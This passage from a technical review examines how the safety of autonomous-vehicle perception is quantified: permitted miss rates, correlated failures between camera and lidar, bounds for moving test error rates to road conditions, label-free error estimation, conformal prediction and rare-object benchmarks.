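Lala assumes that every miss kills someone (h = 1 in the sum). This is far too pessimistic, because most misses harm nobody. If one miss in 1,000 were fatal, the permitted rate on the highway would be 1 in 18,000, which is close to the rate Lala calls excellent.

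Other assumptions make the estimate too lenient. Lala attributes every road death to a failure of perception, and acknowledges that the permitted miss rate must be lower if perception causes only some of them. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic, 2021) suggests reserving between a tenth and a half of the acceptable risk for perception errors, since cars also crash for other reasons. Lala also assumes that drivers make a critical decision every 36 seconds, but suspects that they make one every few seconds in difficult traffic.

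The accepted crash rate is a choice. Lala asks only that the car match human drivers. Gottschalk and colleagues assume that people will want machines to fail 10 to 100 times less often than human drivers do, though they admit they have no scientific justification for this. IFIP WG10.4's *White Paper on IVDS* mentions a limit of one fatal crash per 100 million hours, which is 55 times lower than the human rate in Lala's slides.

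### Ten chances to see a pedestrian

Lala's figure applies to a whole decision, but perception tests usually count misses in single frames, and a car has many frames in which to detect a pedestrian. Suppose a car has ten frames before it is too late to brake, and is permitted to miss the pedestrian in all ten only once in 18 million encounters. If misses in different frames are independent, the permitted miss rate is about 19% per frame, because 0.19 to the tenth power is roughly 1 in 18 million. If a miss in one frame always means a miss in all ten, the permitted rate is only 1 in 18 million frames.

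In practice, detectors tend to miss an object for several frames in a row. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures*, trained a standard lidar detector on public driving data and measured how long it overlooked objects. The average was between a handful of frames and about 50. *The missing link* therefore proposes a formula that bounds the chance of a dangerous sequence of errors, given the error rates in single frames. Engineers would need a separate formula for each driving condition, because conditions can change how errors cluster.

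Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021), in *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, do not need to know how misses in different frames depend on each other. Their example is a car that drives at a constant speed along a straight lane and must brake for stationary objects. To prove the car safe, they assume the worst case, in which the frames fail together as far as possible. The chance of hitting an object is then no higher than the lowest miss rate in any single frame. To prove it unsafe, they assume that misses in different frames are independent. This normally underestimates the risk, because a miss in one frame tends to make a miss in the next more likely, so a car that fails the target even on this assumption is unsafe.

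The collision rate is the rate at which the car encounters objects multiplied by the fraction the system misses. If there is less than one object per 100 km of road and the system misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of them, the car will have less than one collision per 100,000 km. The object rate can come from public road statistics, for example, and the miss rate from a test track. For a target of less than one collision per million km, Vaicenavicius and colleagues calculate that developers would need about 16,000 test approaches and 26,500 km of road observations for 90% confidence, provided that the true rates are half the permitted ones. Showing this by driving alone would take at least 2.3 million km without a collision.

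This saving holds only if the test includes the same kinds of object as the road, in the same proportions, because the calculation multiplies an average number of objects by an average miss rate. If none of the 16,000 approaches involves a person lying down, the result does not cover that hazard. Vaicenavicius and colleagues offer their example for teaching, and concede that brute-force testing may be the only way to prepare a black-box system for a "perfect storm" of unfortunate conditions.

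### How often a miss leads to a crash

The calculations so far treat every miss of a whole hazard as a collision or a death. In their 2022 paper, Popov and colleagues model what happens after the miss. Their simulated car may detect a hazard at once, detect it late or overlook it until it goes away. They took the frequency of hazards from drone recordings of German motorways, counting as a hazard any moment when two vehicles could collide within five seconds if one of them braked or accelerated moderately. On average, a new hazard began 18 seconds after the last one ended.

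The simulated car has almost a 2% chance of a severe accident in 9,100 hours (more than a year of non-stop driving) if its miss rate is 1 in 10,000, and about an 8% chance if it is 1 in 2,000. Popov and colleagues call the safety modest even at the lower miss rate, partly because human drivers go hundreds of millions of kilometres between deaths. But they also quote a human benchmark of one severe accident per 100,000 hours. That is a 9% chance over 9,100 hours, so a miss rate of 1 in 2,000 just meets the benchmark.

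This is about 9,000 times as lenient as Lala's figure for highways. The model's looser accident target and more frequent hazards roughly cancel out, so the difference comes mainly from the chance that a miss causes harm, which is 1 for Lala and about 1 in 10,000 in the model. Popov and colleagues had no data for this number, so they tried a range of values that seemed plausible. A low value may suit one car following another on a motorway, where the gap often opens again without any action, but it can't be right for a person lying in the lane. The recordings they used contained no pedestrians.

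The simulation also showed no visible effect when the average miss lasted 3.2 seconds instead of 0.8, because in the model a late detection carries the same chance of an accident however late it is. On a real motorway, a car at 110 km/h covers another 73 metres in the extra 2.4 seconds.

Hazards that the car perceives correctly can also lead to accidents. If one in a million of them did, the chance of an accident in 9,100 hours would be about 80%, because the car detects thousands of hazards for every one it misses. A safety case that allocates all of its permitted risk to misses would therefore leave none for hazards that the car detects but may still handle badly.

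In *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety*, Popov, Strigini and colleagues (2025) extended the model to fast and slow driving, at junctions and between them. The same miss rate caused the most serious accidents in fast driving between junctions, so they recommend improving perception there first. They class every accident below 15 metres per second (54 km/h) as minor, on the assumption that only four-wheeled vehicles collide. Including pedestrians might change these priorities, since a car at that speed can easily kill one.

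### Multiplying the miss rates of separate sensors

A very low miss rate is expensive to test. Gottschalk and colleagues estimate that directly testing whether perception is safer than human drivers would need at least 1.5 trillion labelled frames. Labelling them would cost at least 1.16 trillion euros, about a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

Redundancy seems to make the required miss rate easier to demonstrate. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss 1 hazard in 4,300, and their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard about once in 18 million encounters. That meets Lala's figure for highways, and developers would only have to test each channel to the much easier standard of 1 miss in 4,300.

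In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set a target of one accident per billion hours from failures such as sensing mistakes. Testing this directly would require recording 3.3 million cars for a year. They instead propose three sub-systems, each developed separately with a different technology, that vote on whether a situation is dangerous. The combined system misses a danger only if at least two of the three sub-systems miss it.

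Their argument doesn't require perfect independence. They assume that any two sub-systems miss the same danger at most c times as often as independent ones would. If each misses with probability p, the vote misses with a probability of at most

3cp²

because three sub-systems form three pairs. If c is small, they need on the order of 100,000 test examples instead of a billion.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect c to be small because sensors have different weaknesses. Radar works in bad weather, when cameras do poorly, but irrelevant metal objects can cause radar errors that a camera would not make. Fog and snow affect both cameras and lidar, but the paper predicts that the camera would miss objects while the lidar would report false ones, because particles in the air reflect its light.

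This prediction may be too optimistic. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) warns that severe weather can corrupt camera and lidar data at the same time, and its tests include simulated fog and snow on both sensors. Some faults also don't depend on the type of sensor. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) gives the example of software that freezes or delays sensor data before the car combines it. Lala adds that different sensors back each other up well in detecting an object but less well in classifying it, which is the step that depends most on machine learning.

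### When the same scenes are hard for every channel

Engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars, when they had separate teams write versions of the same critical program in the hope that the versions would fail independently. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that they may not, even if the teams never communicate, because some inputs are harder and every team is more likely to get those wrong.

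For perception, let q be the chance that a channel misses the hazard in a particular scene, and suppose that q is the same for both channels. If the channels fail independently within a scene, both miss with probability q². The joint miss rate over all scenes is the average of q², or

E[q²] = (E[q])² + Var(q)

The first term is the product of the two overall miss rates. The second is the variance of q, which is positive unless all scenes are equally hard, so the product alone is too low.

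The error can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that q is 0.0001 in 99.9% of scenes and 0.5 in the rest. Each channel misses 6 hazards in 10,000 overall, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint miss per 2.8 million hazards. The true rate is one in 4,000, about 700 times as high, and nearly all the joint misses happen in the scenes where q is 0.5. Adding the second channel cuts misses by a factor of 2.4, rather than the factor of almost 1,700 calculated by multiplying the rates.

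In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the analysis to channels that tend to fail on different inputs. The joint miss rate is then the product of the two overall miss rates plus the covariance, across inputs, of the two channels' miss probabilities. If the lidar's hard scenes in the example are a different 0.1% from the camera's, the covariance is negative, and the joint miss rate is only about a third of the product. Diverse sensors can therefore have fewer joint misses than independent ones. But a fallen motorcyclist may be hard for both networks to detect if neither one's training data includes such a case, even though the networks use different sensors.

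### Measured overlap between camera and lidar

According to *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024), the performance of camera detectors depends more on a pedestrian's distance and apparent size, and that of lidar detectors more on the pedestrian's speed and other attributes. The two types of detector still miss some of the same objects. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera-only and a lidar-only detector on the same scenes from a public data set and recorded which of 187,544 objects each one detected. The table compares their counts of joint misses with the number expected if misses were independent.

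| Objects | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 21.3% | 31.2% |
| Within 10 metres | 18.7% | 15.6% | 2.9% | 5.2% |
| Pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 29.4% | 37.1% |
| Bicycles | 64.5% | 60.2% | 38.8% | 46.0% |

Across all objects, the correlation between the two detectors' misses is about 0.40, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means they always miss together. Part of this correlation arises because distant objects are harder for both to detect. Within 10 metres it drops to about 0.16, but joint misses are still 1.8 times as common as they would be if the detectors missed objects independently.

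These miss rates are much higher than a finished car's would be, because each detector worked alone and Cao and colleagues counted an object as missed if the detector placed it too inaccurately. The high rates also make the overlap look small. When each channel misses about half of all objects, joint misses can be at most about twice as common as the product of the two rates. At low miss rates, the same correlation makes joint misses exceed that product by a much larger factor. In the example with 700 times too many joint misses, the correlation is 0.42, close to the correlation in these measurements.

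The counts also show a problem with two-out-of-three voting. The third sensor would have to decide on 31% of the objects, because only one of the two detectors found them. Small objects often depend on the camera. For example, 16.8% of traffic cones were detected only by the camera, compared with 2.9% of trucks. A car could instead react whenever any one sensor reports an object, but it would then also react to every sensor's false alarms.

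For two channels with the same low miss rate p and a correlation of ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues give the joint miss rate as approximately

ρp + p²

For the pair to meet Lala's highway figure, each channel could miss only about 1 hazard in 7 million if the channels have a correlation of 0.4, or 1 in 4,300 if they are independent.

Gottschalk and colleagues also measured correlations between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs, and found values from 0.57 to 0.74. Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation most, while using different architectures hardly changed it. A special training method could reduce the correlation to zero, but it made the individual networks worse. These tasks are much simpler than driving, and both networks in a pair received the same image, so the values are probably higher than the correlation between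 a camera and a lidar.

One possible remedy is to multiply the miss rates only within groups of similar scenes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect camera and lidar errors to be almost independent once the weather and scene layout are fixed. In the example with easy and hard scenes, multiplying within each group and then adding up the results gives the correct rate. Gottschalk and colleagues tried something similar by grouping images by how uncertain the networks were. The correlation was still at least 0.23 in every group, and close to 1 where the networks were most confident, so the networks shared nearly all their confident mistakes.

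Developers could also test whether the correlation is low enough to ignore. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that this takes about as many samples as testing the whole system directly, even if the true correlation is zero. Developers who add a second channel to avoid an impossibly large test would therefore need one of about the same size to show that the two channels are independent enough.

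## Calculations that carry an error rate from test data to the road

The miss rates in a risk calculation come from test data, and they may not hold on roads that differ from those in the data. Engineers can correct for some differences, most easily when only the mix of conditions changes and the system performs as before within each condition.

### The same errors in a different mix

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a perception system misses 0.1% of objects in clear daylight, 1% in night rain and 20% of rare objects. The table shows its overall miss rate for a test mix and a road mix.

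| Condition | Miss rate | Share of test data | Contribution in test | Share of road encounters | Contribution on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 0.1% | 90% | 0.09% | 80% | 0.08% |
| Night rain | 1% | 9% | 0.09% | 15% | 0.15% |
| Rare objects | 20% | 1% | 0.20% | 5% | 1.00% |
| All | | 100% | 0.38% | 100% | 1.23% |

The same system misses more than three times as many objects on the road as in the test data. Nearly all of the increase comes from rare objects.

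Software engineers call the list of road shares the operational profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the same weighted sum to calculate the chance that a car fails in a randomly chosen driving scenario. They list the profile as an open problem because new roads and roadworks keep changing it.

The sum also requires separate counts of misses and false alarms, which logs don't always provide. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) gives the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions in one set of conditions, with two misses and two false alarms. A log that records only "four failures" would look the same if all four were misses. Salako and Muhammad show that engineers who use such logs can reach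 dangerously optimistic conclusions even when they try to be cautious.

### How much doubt a small sample leaves

If the test set in the table has 10,000 objects, only 100 of them are rare, and the system misses 20 of those. With so few examples, the true miss rate for rare objects could be as high as about 28% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Using that limit instead of 20% adds 0.39 percentage points to the road miss rate. Using the upper limits for night rain and clear daylight adds 0.11 and 0.06 points, so the 100 rare objects add more uncertainty to the road miss rate than the other 9,900 combined.

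If a system passes n independent tests without an error, its miss rate is at most about 3/n at 95% confidence, by the same reasoning as in the mileage calculations. The limit is 3% after 100 error-free tests and 0.033% after 9,000.

The rule fails if the tests are not independent, and 10,000 frames of one well-lit pedestrian are closer to one test than to 10,000. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, consider the extreme case in which every test has the same outcome. In that case, a system that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 99.99% probability of passing a series of tests of any length.

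Salako and Zhao also calculate what happens when an assessor allows a 5% chance that outcomes cluster in this way. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, confidence in the system rises at first and then falls towards zero as error-free tests accumulate. As the run of successes grows very long, it becomes more likely that the tests are too easy or that the testers' checks miss failures.

### A bound for a changed mix

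Suppose now that a better system detects all 10,000 test objects. Engineers could apply the 3/n limit to each condition, multiply by the road shares and add the results to get 0.23%. This is too pessimistic, because it assumes that the miss rate is at its upper limit in all three conditions at once.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, derive a tighter limit. Let q_i be the unknown miss rate in condition i, n_i the number of tests there and p_i the condition's share of road encounters. The chance of passing every test is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over all conditions. Bishop and Povyakalo discard every combination of miss rates for which this chance is below 5%. Since (1 − q)^n is never larger than exp(−qn), all the combinations they keep satisfy

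Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3

The left side is the number of test objects the system would be expected to miss, and that number can't be more than about three.

The next step is to find the highest road miss rate, Σ p_i q_i, that this limit allows. In the worst case, all three expected misses belong to the condition where they matter most on the road, which is the one with the largest ratio of road share to tests. At confidence 1 − α, the road miss rate is therefore at most

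max(p_i / n_i) × ln(1/α)

In the illustration, the largest ratio is 0.05/100, for rare objects, and the bound is 0.15%. If the road mix had matched the test mix, every ratio would have been 1/10,000 and the bound would have been 0.03%. The bound is five times as high because rare objects are five times as common on the road as in the test. Bishop and Povyakalo describe this as a loss of relevant tests. Here, the 10,000 tests give the same bound as 2,000 tests with the road's mix would.

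In the paper's example, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of demand, with only six tests in the rarest class. If the classes occur in the same proportions in use as in the tests, the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. If the rarest class makes up 10.2% of demands in use rather than 0.2%, the formula gives a bound 51 times as high. An exact numerical solution gives a factor of 40, so the formula is somewhat conservative.

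The problem is worse for a condition with no tests, because the test data cannot rule out a miss rate of 100% there. Any upper bound on the overall miss rate must therefore be at least that condition's share of cases on the road.

Bishop and Povyakalo developed the method for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor when something goes wrong. If such a system fails a test, engineers correct the software and start again, so the final test has no failures. Perception software misses some objects in any large test, so the formula suits rarer events, such as missing a pedestrian until it is too late to brake. For ordinary misses, engineers need upper limits like the 28% for rare objects.

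Bishop (2002) derived an earlier result for conventional programs in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the chance that it stays hidden for T tests and then causes a failure on the next one is λ(1 − λ)^T, which is always below 1/(eT), where e is about 2.72. A program with N faults therefore has a probability below N/(eT) of failing on the next test. As in the formula for the risk left after T miles, the worst faults are those that appear about once in T tests.

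Bishop adjusts this bound for new inputs by multiplying it by a scale factor. The factor is the average, weighted by segment length, of how often each segment of code runs in use divided by how often it ran in testing. Bishop tried this on a reactor-protection program with 12 known faults. When testing used mostly mid-range inputs and operation used all values equally, the factor was 115. When the two were swapped, it was 0.9, because testing had already exercised the code for extreme values. The calculated failure rates stayed below the rescaled bounds in both cases.

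This calculation depends on different inputs running different parts of the program. A neural network performs nearly the same operations on every image, so counting the code that ran shows little about which objects the network has learned to detect. For perception, engineers have to count the tests run under each condition instead.

### Choosing a test mix for an unknown road

Bishop also describes a "fair" test for simple branching programs, in which each branch runs in proportion to the amount of code it leads to. The bound then stays the same whatever mix of inputs the program later receives. In real programs, loops and shared subroutines usually prevent a perfectly fair test.

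The bound for conditions leads to a similar rule for perception tests. The worst condition is the one with the largest p_i/n_i, so the number of tests in each condition should be proportional to the largest share of encounters that the condition could plausibly have on the road. Suppose clear daylight could make up at most 95% of encounters, night rain 30% and rare objects 10%. With 9,500, 3,000 and 1,000 error-free tests respectively, the miss rate is below 0.03% for any mix within these limits. This takes 35% more tests than the original 10,000. With the original test set, the bound could rise to 0.3%.

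If engineers know nothing about the mix of conditions on the road, they need 10,000 tests in each condition to get the same bound. Equal numbers of tests are then the best choice, but the total grows with the number of conditions, which is a problem when the list of rare objects is long.

Protection takes fewer extra tests when the uncertainty is small. In Bishop and Povyakalo's five-class example, 300 extra tests in the rarest class limit the increase to a factor of 2.3 if any one class becomes ten percentage points more common. Adding 300 tests to every class, which raises the total by half, prevents any increase.

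The mix of test conditions that gives the best bound may not be the best for finding faults. Zhao and colleagues consider a single fault that lies within one of n conditions. Splitting the tests equally among the conditions finds the fault sooner than matching their frequencies on the road only if that condition makes up less than 1/n of road encounters. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once in 5,000 years of use on average. Fixing many faults this rare would do little to make a car safer.

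Developers may use simulation for extra tests of rare conditions, but simulators can have errors too. In an example with invented numbers, Zhao and colleagues compare 500 real scenarios, with near-misses in 3.4%, and 2,000 simulated ones, with near-misses in 2.25%. They accept the simulator only if there is 95% confidence that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other, and it passes only after its developers improve it. Another 50,000 simulated scenarios then give a rate between 2.7% and 3.0%. This range applies only to the simulator, and with a tolerance of two points, the real rate could still be almost 5%.

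More simulated tests reduce random error but can't remove a bias in the simulator. Zhao and colleagues add that when failures are very rare, a small real sample will usually contain none. Engineers then have little to compare the simulator with.

### Weighting individual images

A new camera or an unfamiliar city can change the images in ways that a short list of conditions doesn't describe. Importance weighting gives each test image its own weight,

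w(x) = p_road(x) / p_test(x)

which is how much more likely that image is on the road than in the test data. Engineers multiply each error by the weight of its image and average over the test set. If the correct label and the system's output for a given image stay the same, this gives the right road error rate on average. In the table's example, the weights are 0.89 for clear daylight, 1.67 for night rain and 5 for rare objects, and the result is again 1.23%.

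Large weights make the estimate less certain because a few images then count for a lot. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

For 10,000 images with the weights above, the formula gives an effective sample size of about 8,260, but it doesn't account for where the errors are. In this example, the 100 rare objects contribute 93% of the variance, and the estimate is only about as precise as one from 2,800 images drawn directly from the road.

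Suppose the test set contains one rare object among its 10,000 images, while rare objects still make up 5% of encounters. The image with that object has a weight of 500, and the effective sample size is 386. Rare objects add five percentage points to the estimated miss rate if the system misses that object, and nothing if it detects it.

If the test set contains no rare objects, the calculation still produces a number, but it leaves out 5% of the encounters. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) gives the general condition that testers must have some chance of trying every scenario in which an accident could happen on the road. Even when this condition holds, an estimate from a strictly limited number of tests may be inaccurate, as *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024)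 points out.

Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022), in *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, warn that rare failures can lead to a dangerous underestimate that is extremely hard to notice. They deliberately sample more of the difficult cases, then use importance weighting to correct for that choice. This cut the number of samples needed for a 10% relative error by a factor of 43. The approach works when testers know how likely each case is on the road, which they don't for an object nobody has recorded.

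Nobody can write down the probability of a camera image, so engineers estimate the weights. They can do this by training a classifier to distinguish test data from road data. If the two data sets are the same size and the classifier assigns an input probability h of coming from the road, the input's weight is h/(1 − h). If the classifier separates the two data sets perfectly, every weight is zero or infinite and the method fails.

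Lu, Wang and colleagues tried a version of this on road tests by the Chinese company DiDi (*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation*, 2026). A neural network summarised each recorded scenario in 64 numbers, and a classifier then predicted which of two data sets the scenario came from. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier was right 53.3% of the time when the data sets came from different weeks in the same region, and 66.5% of the time when they came from different regions in the same week.

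Lu and colleagues then reweighted one week's results to predict the rate of uncomfortable driving in two later weeks, and came within 1% of the measured rates. This is a good result for real driving data, although the weeks differed little even before reweighting and discomfort is much more common than a dangerous miss. Their method needs similar scenarios in both data sets. It limits very large weights, and either leaves out groups with no earlier examples or gives them a small artificial share.

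The result also depended on how many numbers the network used to summarise a scenario. With 128 instead of 64, the method found no local differences to correct. The summaries are based on the car's logs of its surroundings, such as the positions and types of other road users. An object the car missed would presumably be absent from those logs, so the weights could not account for it.

### A bound from learning theory

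A bound would be more useful to a safety case than an estimate, because it limits how wrong the test result can be. The best-known one comes from research on domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another. Shai Ben-David and colleagues published it in 2010. For a model h from a given family of models, such as all networks with the same design, it is

error_road(h) ≤ error_test(h) + ½ d + λ

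The term ½ d measures the difference between the test and road data. Any two models in this family disagree on some share of the inputs, and that share may differ between test and road. The term is the largest such difference for any pair of models. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of test error and road error that any single model in the family can achieve.

In the table's example, night rain and rare objects together are ten percentage points more common on the road than in the test. For a family flexible enough to pick out these conditions, ½ d is ten points, so the bound is at least 10.38%, although the true rate is 1.23%. The bound is so high because it allows for a model that fails on every additional difficult encounter.

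Measured differences between places are larger. If a classifier can tell which of two data sets a sample came from 66.5% of the time, the data sets differ by at least 33 points, twice the classifier's advantage over guessing. If the perception models could tell Lu and colleagues' regions apart equally well, the bound on the road error rate would be above 33%, even for a system with no test errors. With about 20,000 test scenarios, Lu and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of two points but not much less, so a comparison of that size could not support a bound far below 2%, even if test and road were identical.

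Engineers also can't calculate λ without correct labels for road data, and if they had enough of those, they could measure the road error directly. The bound helps explain why learning carries over between similar places, but it is far too loose to support a claim of one miss in millions.

### Predicting errors without labels

Fleets record far more images than people can label, so researchers have tried to predict a system's error rate from its outputs on unlabelled images. The simplest method averages the system's confidence scores. This average equals the system's accuracy if its confidence is right at every level, so that, for example, outputs with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time. Systems are often overconfident on unfamiliar images, so other methods use labelled familiar data to find a correction or a threshold. The threshold method finds the confidence level at which the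 share of outputs above it matches the known accuracy on the familiar data. The share of outputs above that level on the new images is then the predicted accuracy.

*LanePerf* (Wu, Slieter and colleagues, 2025) compares five such methods with a new one for software that detects lane markings. Each method estimates the software's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of real lanes it detects with the share of reported lanes that are real. The researchers trained the software on one condition, such as clear weather, and predicted its score on short clips from other conditions.

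| Method | Basis of the prediction | Average error in predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| LanePerf | Image and lane features, fitted to known scores | 0.117 |
| Average confidence | Mean confidence of reported lanes | 0.130 |
| Feature distance | Change in the network's internal features | 0.168 |
| Difference of confidence | Mean confidence plus a fixed correction | 0.176 |
| Confidence threshold | Share of reported lanes above a fitted threshold | 0.183 |
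| Energy | Strength of the network's raw outputs | 0.213 |

These errors are large compared with the changes the methods are supposed to detect, such as the 0.14 drop in the software's actual score from clear weather (0.61) to rain (0.47). All the methods did worst or nearly worst in car parks, the least familiar setting. The corrections for overconfidence also made the predictions less accurate, which Wu and colleagues attribute to fitting the corrections on data from the familiar condition.

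Average confidence covers only the objects that the system reports. This is a weakness for safety, because a missed pedestrian has no score and can't lower the average. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the method gave a score of zero whenever the software found no lanes, even when the road had none. LanePerf handles such cases better because it also uses features of the whole image.

Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, use some of the information that object detectors normally discard. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes, then keeps the most confident ones. Many confident boxes around the same object suggest a correct detection, while a cluster of unconfident boxes suggests an error. Yoo and colleagues use artificially degraded images to fit the relation between these patterns and accuracy. They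 report better predictions than earlier methods, but the method still gets no information from an object that produces no boxes.

The errors can also be in the dangerous direction. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) shows that methods based on average confidence tend to overestimate how well radar detectors perform after conditions change. The overestimate is closely related to how much the mix of labels in the detector's output has changed. The paper's alternative method compares the mix of labels in the output with the mix in the training data. This method might give misleading estimates in a city where the true mix also differs from the training data, for example because there are more cyclists.

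Another approach compares several models. In 2021, John Miller and colleagues reported that when they plotted many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on changed data, the points often lay close to a straight line, a pattern they called "accuracy on the line". Christina Baek and colleagues later found that where this pattern holds, the rate at which pairs of models agree follows nearly the same line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can find the line from unlabelled images and use it to estimate accuracy on the changed data. Wu and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison because training several models takes too many resources.

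The line doesn't appear for every change, and was weak for tissue slides from different hospitals, for example. It also concerns average accuracy, which can hide large differences on rare objects. Suppose a second system misses 0.2% of objects in clear daylight, 1.5% in night rain and 6.5% of rare objects. Its miss rate in the test mix is 0.38%, the same as the original system's, but on the road it is 0.71%, compared with the original's 1.23%. Agreement is also misleading when models make the same mistakes, as the pairs of networks in Gottschalk and colleagues' experiments often did.

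Methods that use only images and outputs can't detect concept shift, in which the correct label changes while the images stay the same. They are useful for deciding which recordings people should label first, but they can't replace the labels in a safety argument.

### Conformal prediction when conditions change

Conformal prediction uses labelled examples to set a threshold with a guaranteed error rate. Engineers could record the network's confidence for 999 labelled pedestrians and use the 50th lowest score as the detection threshold. A new pedestrian is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance of scoring below the threshold is at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%. The guarantee holds however poor the network is, but a poor network will need a low threshold and produce many false alarms.

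Guaranteeing a very low miss rate requires a lot of data. With 999 labelled pedestrians, the strictest useful threshold is the lowest score among them, which guarantees a miss rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A guarantee of one in a million would require about a million labelled pedestrians. No threshold can recover pedestrians to whom the system gives no score.

The calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new pedestrian could have been any of those in the labelled set. This assumption no longer holds when conditions change. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows the guarantee failing when the images change, and also when only the mix of diagnoses changes. The second failure happens because the guarantee is an average over all classes, so a method can meet a 95% target overall while failing badly on a rare class. It misses the target once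 that class becomes more common.

Engineers can choose a threshold for the worst condition they have data on. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on image data from 26 groups in varying mixes. The standard method missed its target in some mixes. The worst-case method always met the target but was far more cautious than necessary, which in driving would mean many more false alarms. The paper's own methods kept the guarantee with less excess caution by adapting to the mix, but they still require examples from every group.

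If a change is limited in size, theory can limit how much the error rate rises. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses a theorem in which the guaranteed maximum error rate rises by about 2d − d², where d is the most that the change alters the probability of any event involving the scores. If d equalled the smallest difference consistent with Lu and colleagues' results, a guaranteed maximum of 5% would become 18% between weeks and 60% between regions. Actual error rates could be much lower, since a change in scenery may hardly affect the scores, but engineers would need labelled examples from the new region to show this.

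Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, use the model's own predictions in place of such labels. On sets of small images, this reduced the loss of coverage, but the model had to give longer lists of possible labels. The lower limits they derive on coverage depend on how much the data have changed, so the user still has to know or assume the size of that change.

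### What a safety argument has to assume

To use a test error rate in a safety argument, engineers have to assume that every encounter on the road belongs to a condition they have tested. Test data can't prove this, but the Good-Turing method can estimate the share of encounters that will be of a kind not in the data. If that share is 1 in 10,000, the system might miss all of those encounters, so engineers should add 1 in 10,000 to the miss rate they claim.

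These calculations also assume that the miss rate within each condition is the same on the road as in the test. This is doubtful for a category as broad as "rare objects". Suppose half the rare objects in the test are sofas, which the system always detects, and half are people lying down, of whom it misses 40%. The average miss rate is 20%, but in a city where all the rare objects are people lying down, it is 40%. Splitting the category makes the assumption more plausible, but each part then has fewer tests, so its 3/n limit is higher.

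The argument also needs a value or an upper limit for each condition's share of driving. Weather records and maps can provide this for night rain or tunnels. The share for rare objects is harder to establish, because a fleet's own perception system can't count the objects it misses. People have to check a random sample of recordings that is large enough to include some of these objects.

Other assumptions concern the tests. The software must stay the same, as in the mileage calculations, and developers can ensure this by testing the exact version they deploy. The 3/n rule also needs independent tests, and developers can come closer to independence by taking test examples from many separate drives. Finally, the labels must be correct, because an object that both the system and the human labeller overlook never counts as a miss.

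Labelled data from the new place can replace several of these assumptions with a measurement, but the 3/n rule still applies. If the system detects 300 randomly chosen pedestrians in a new city without a miss, engineers can claim a miss rate below 1% there. To claim a rate below one in a million, they would need three million pedestrians without a miss.

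## Benchmark tests on rare and unknown objects

In the calculations above, the miss rate for rare objects adds the most risk and is the least certain number. Researchers measure it with benchmarks, which are shared sets of labelled recordings with a fixed scoring method. A benchmark lets them compare detectors on the same objects, but the scores depend on which objects its builders chose and what they count as a detection.

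### Who decides what is rare

Most benchmark builders start from a list of object classes. *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Mercedes-Benz and the Esslingen University of Applied Sciences, lists 90 classes that matter for driving but seldom appear in driving data, such as deer, wheelchairs and people on crutches. It includes dogs because they are common in daily life but appear in very few driving images.

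A list of rare cases made by people may not match what is rare for the software. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, note that an earlier scheme counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some BMW and Daimler systems drive the car only in traffic jams. Like Koopman, they instead define corner cases as inputs whose probability in the training data is close to zero, which implies that every system needs its own test.

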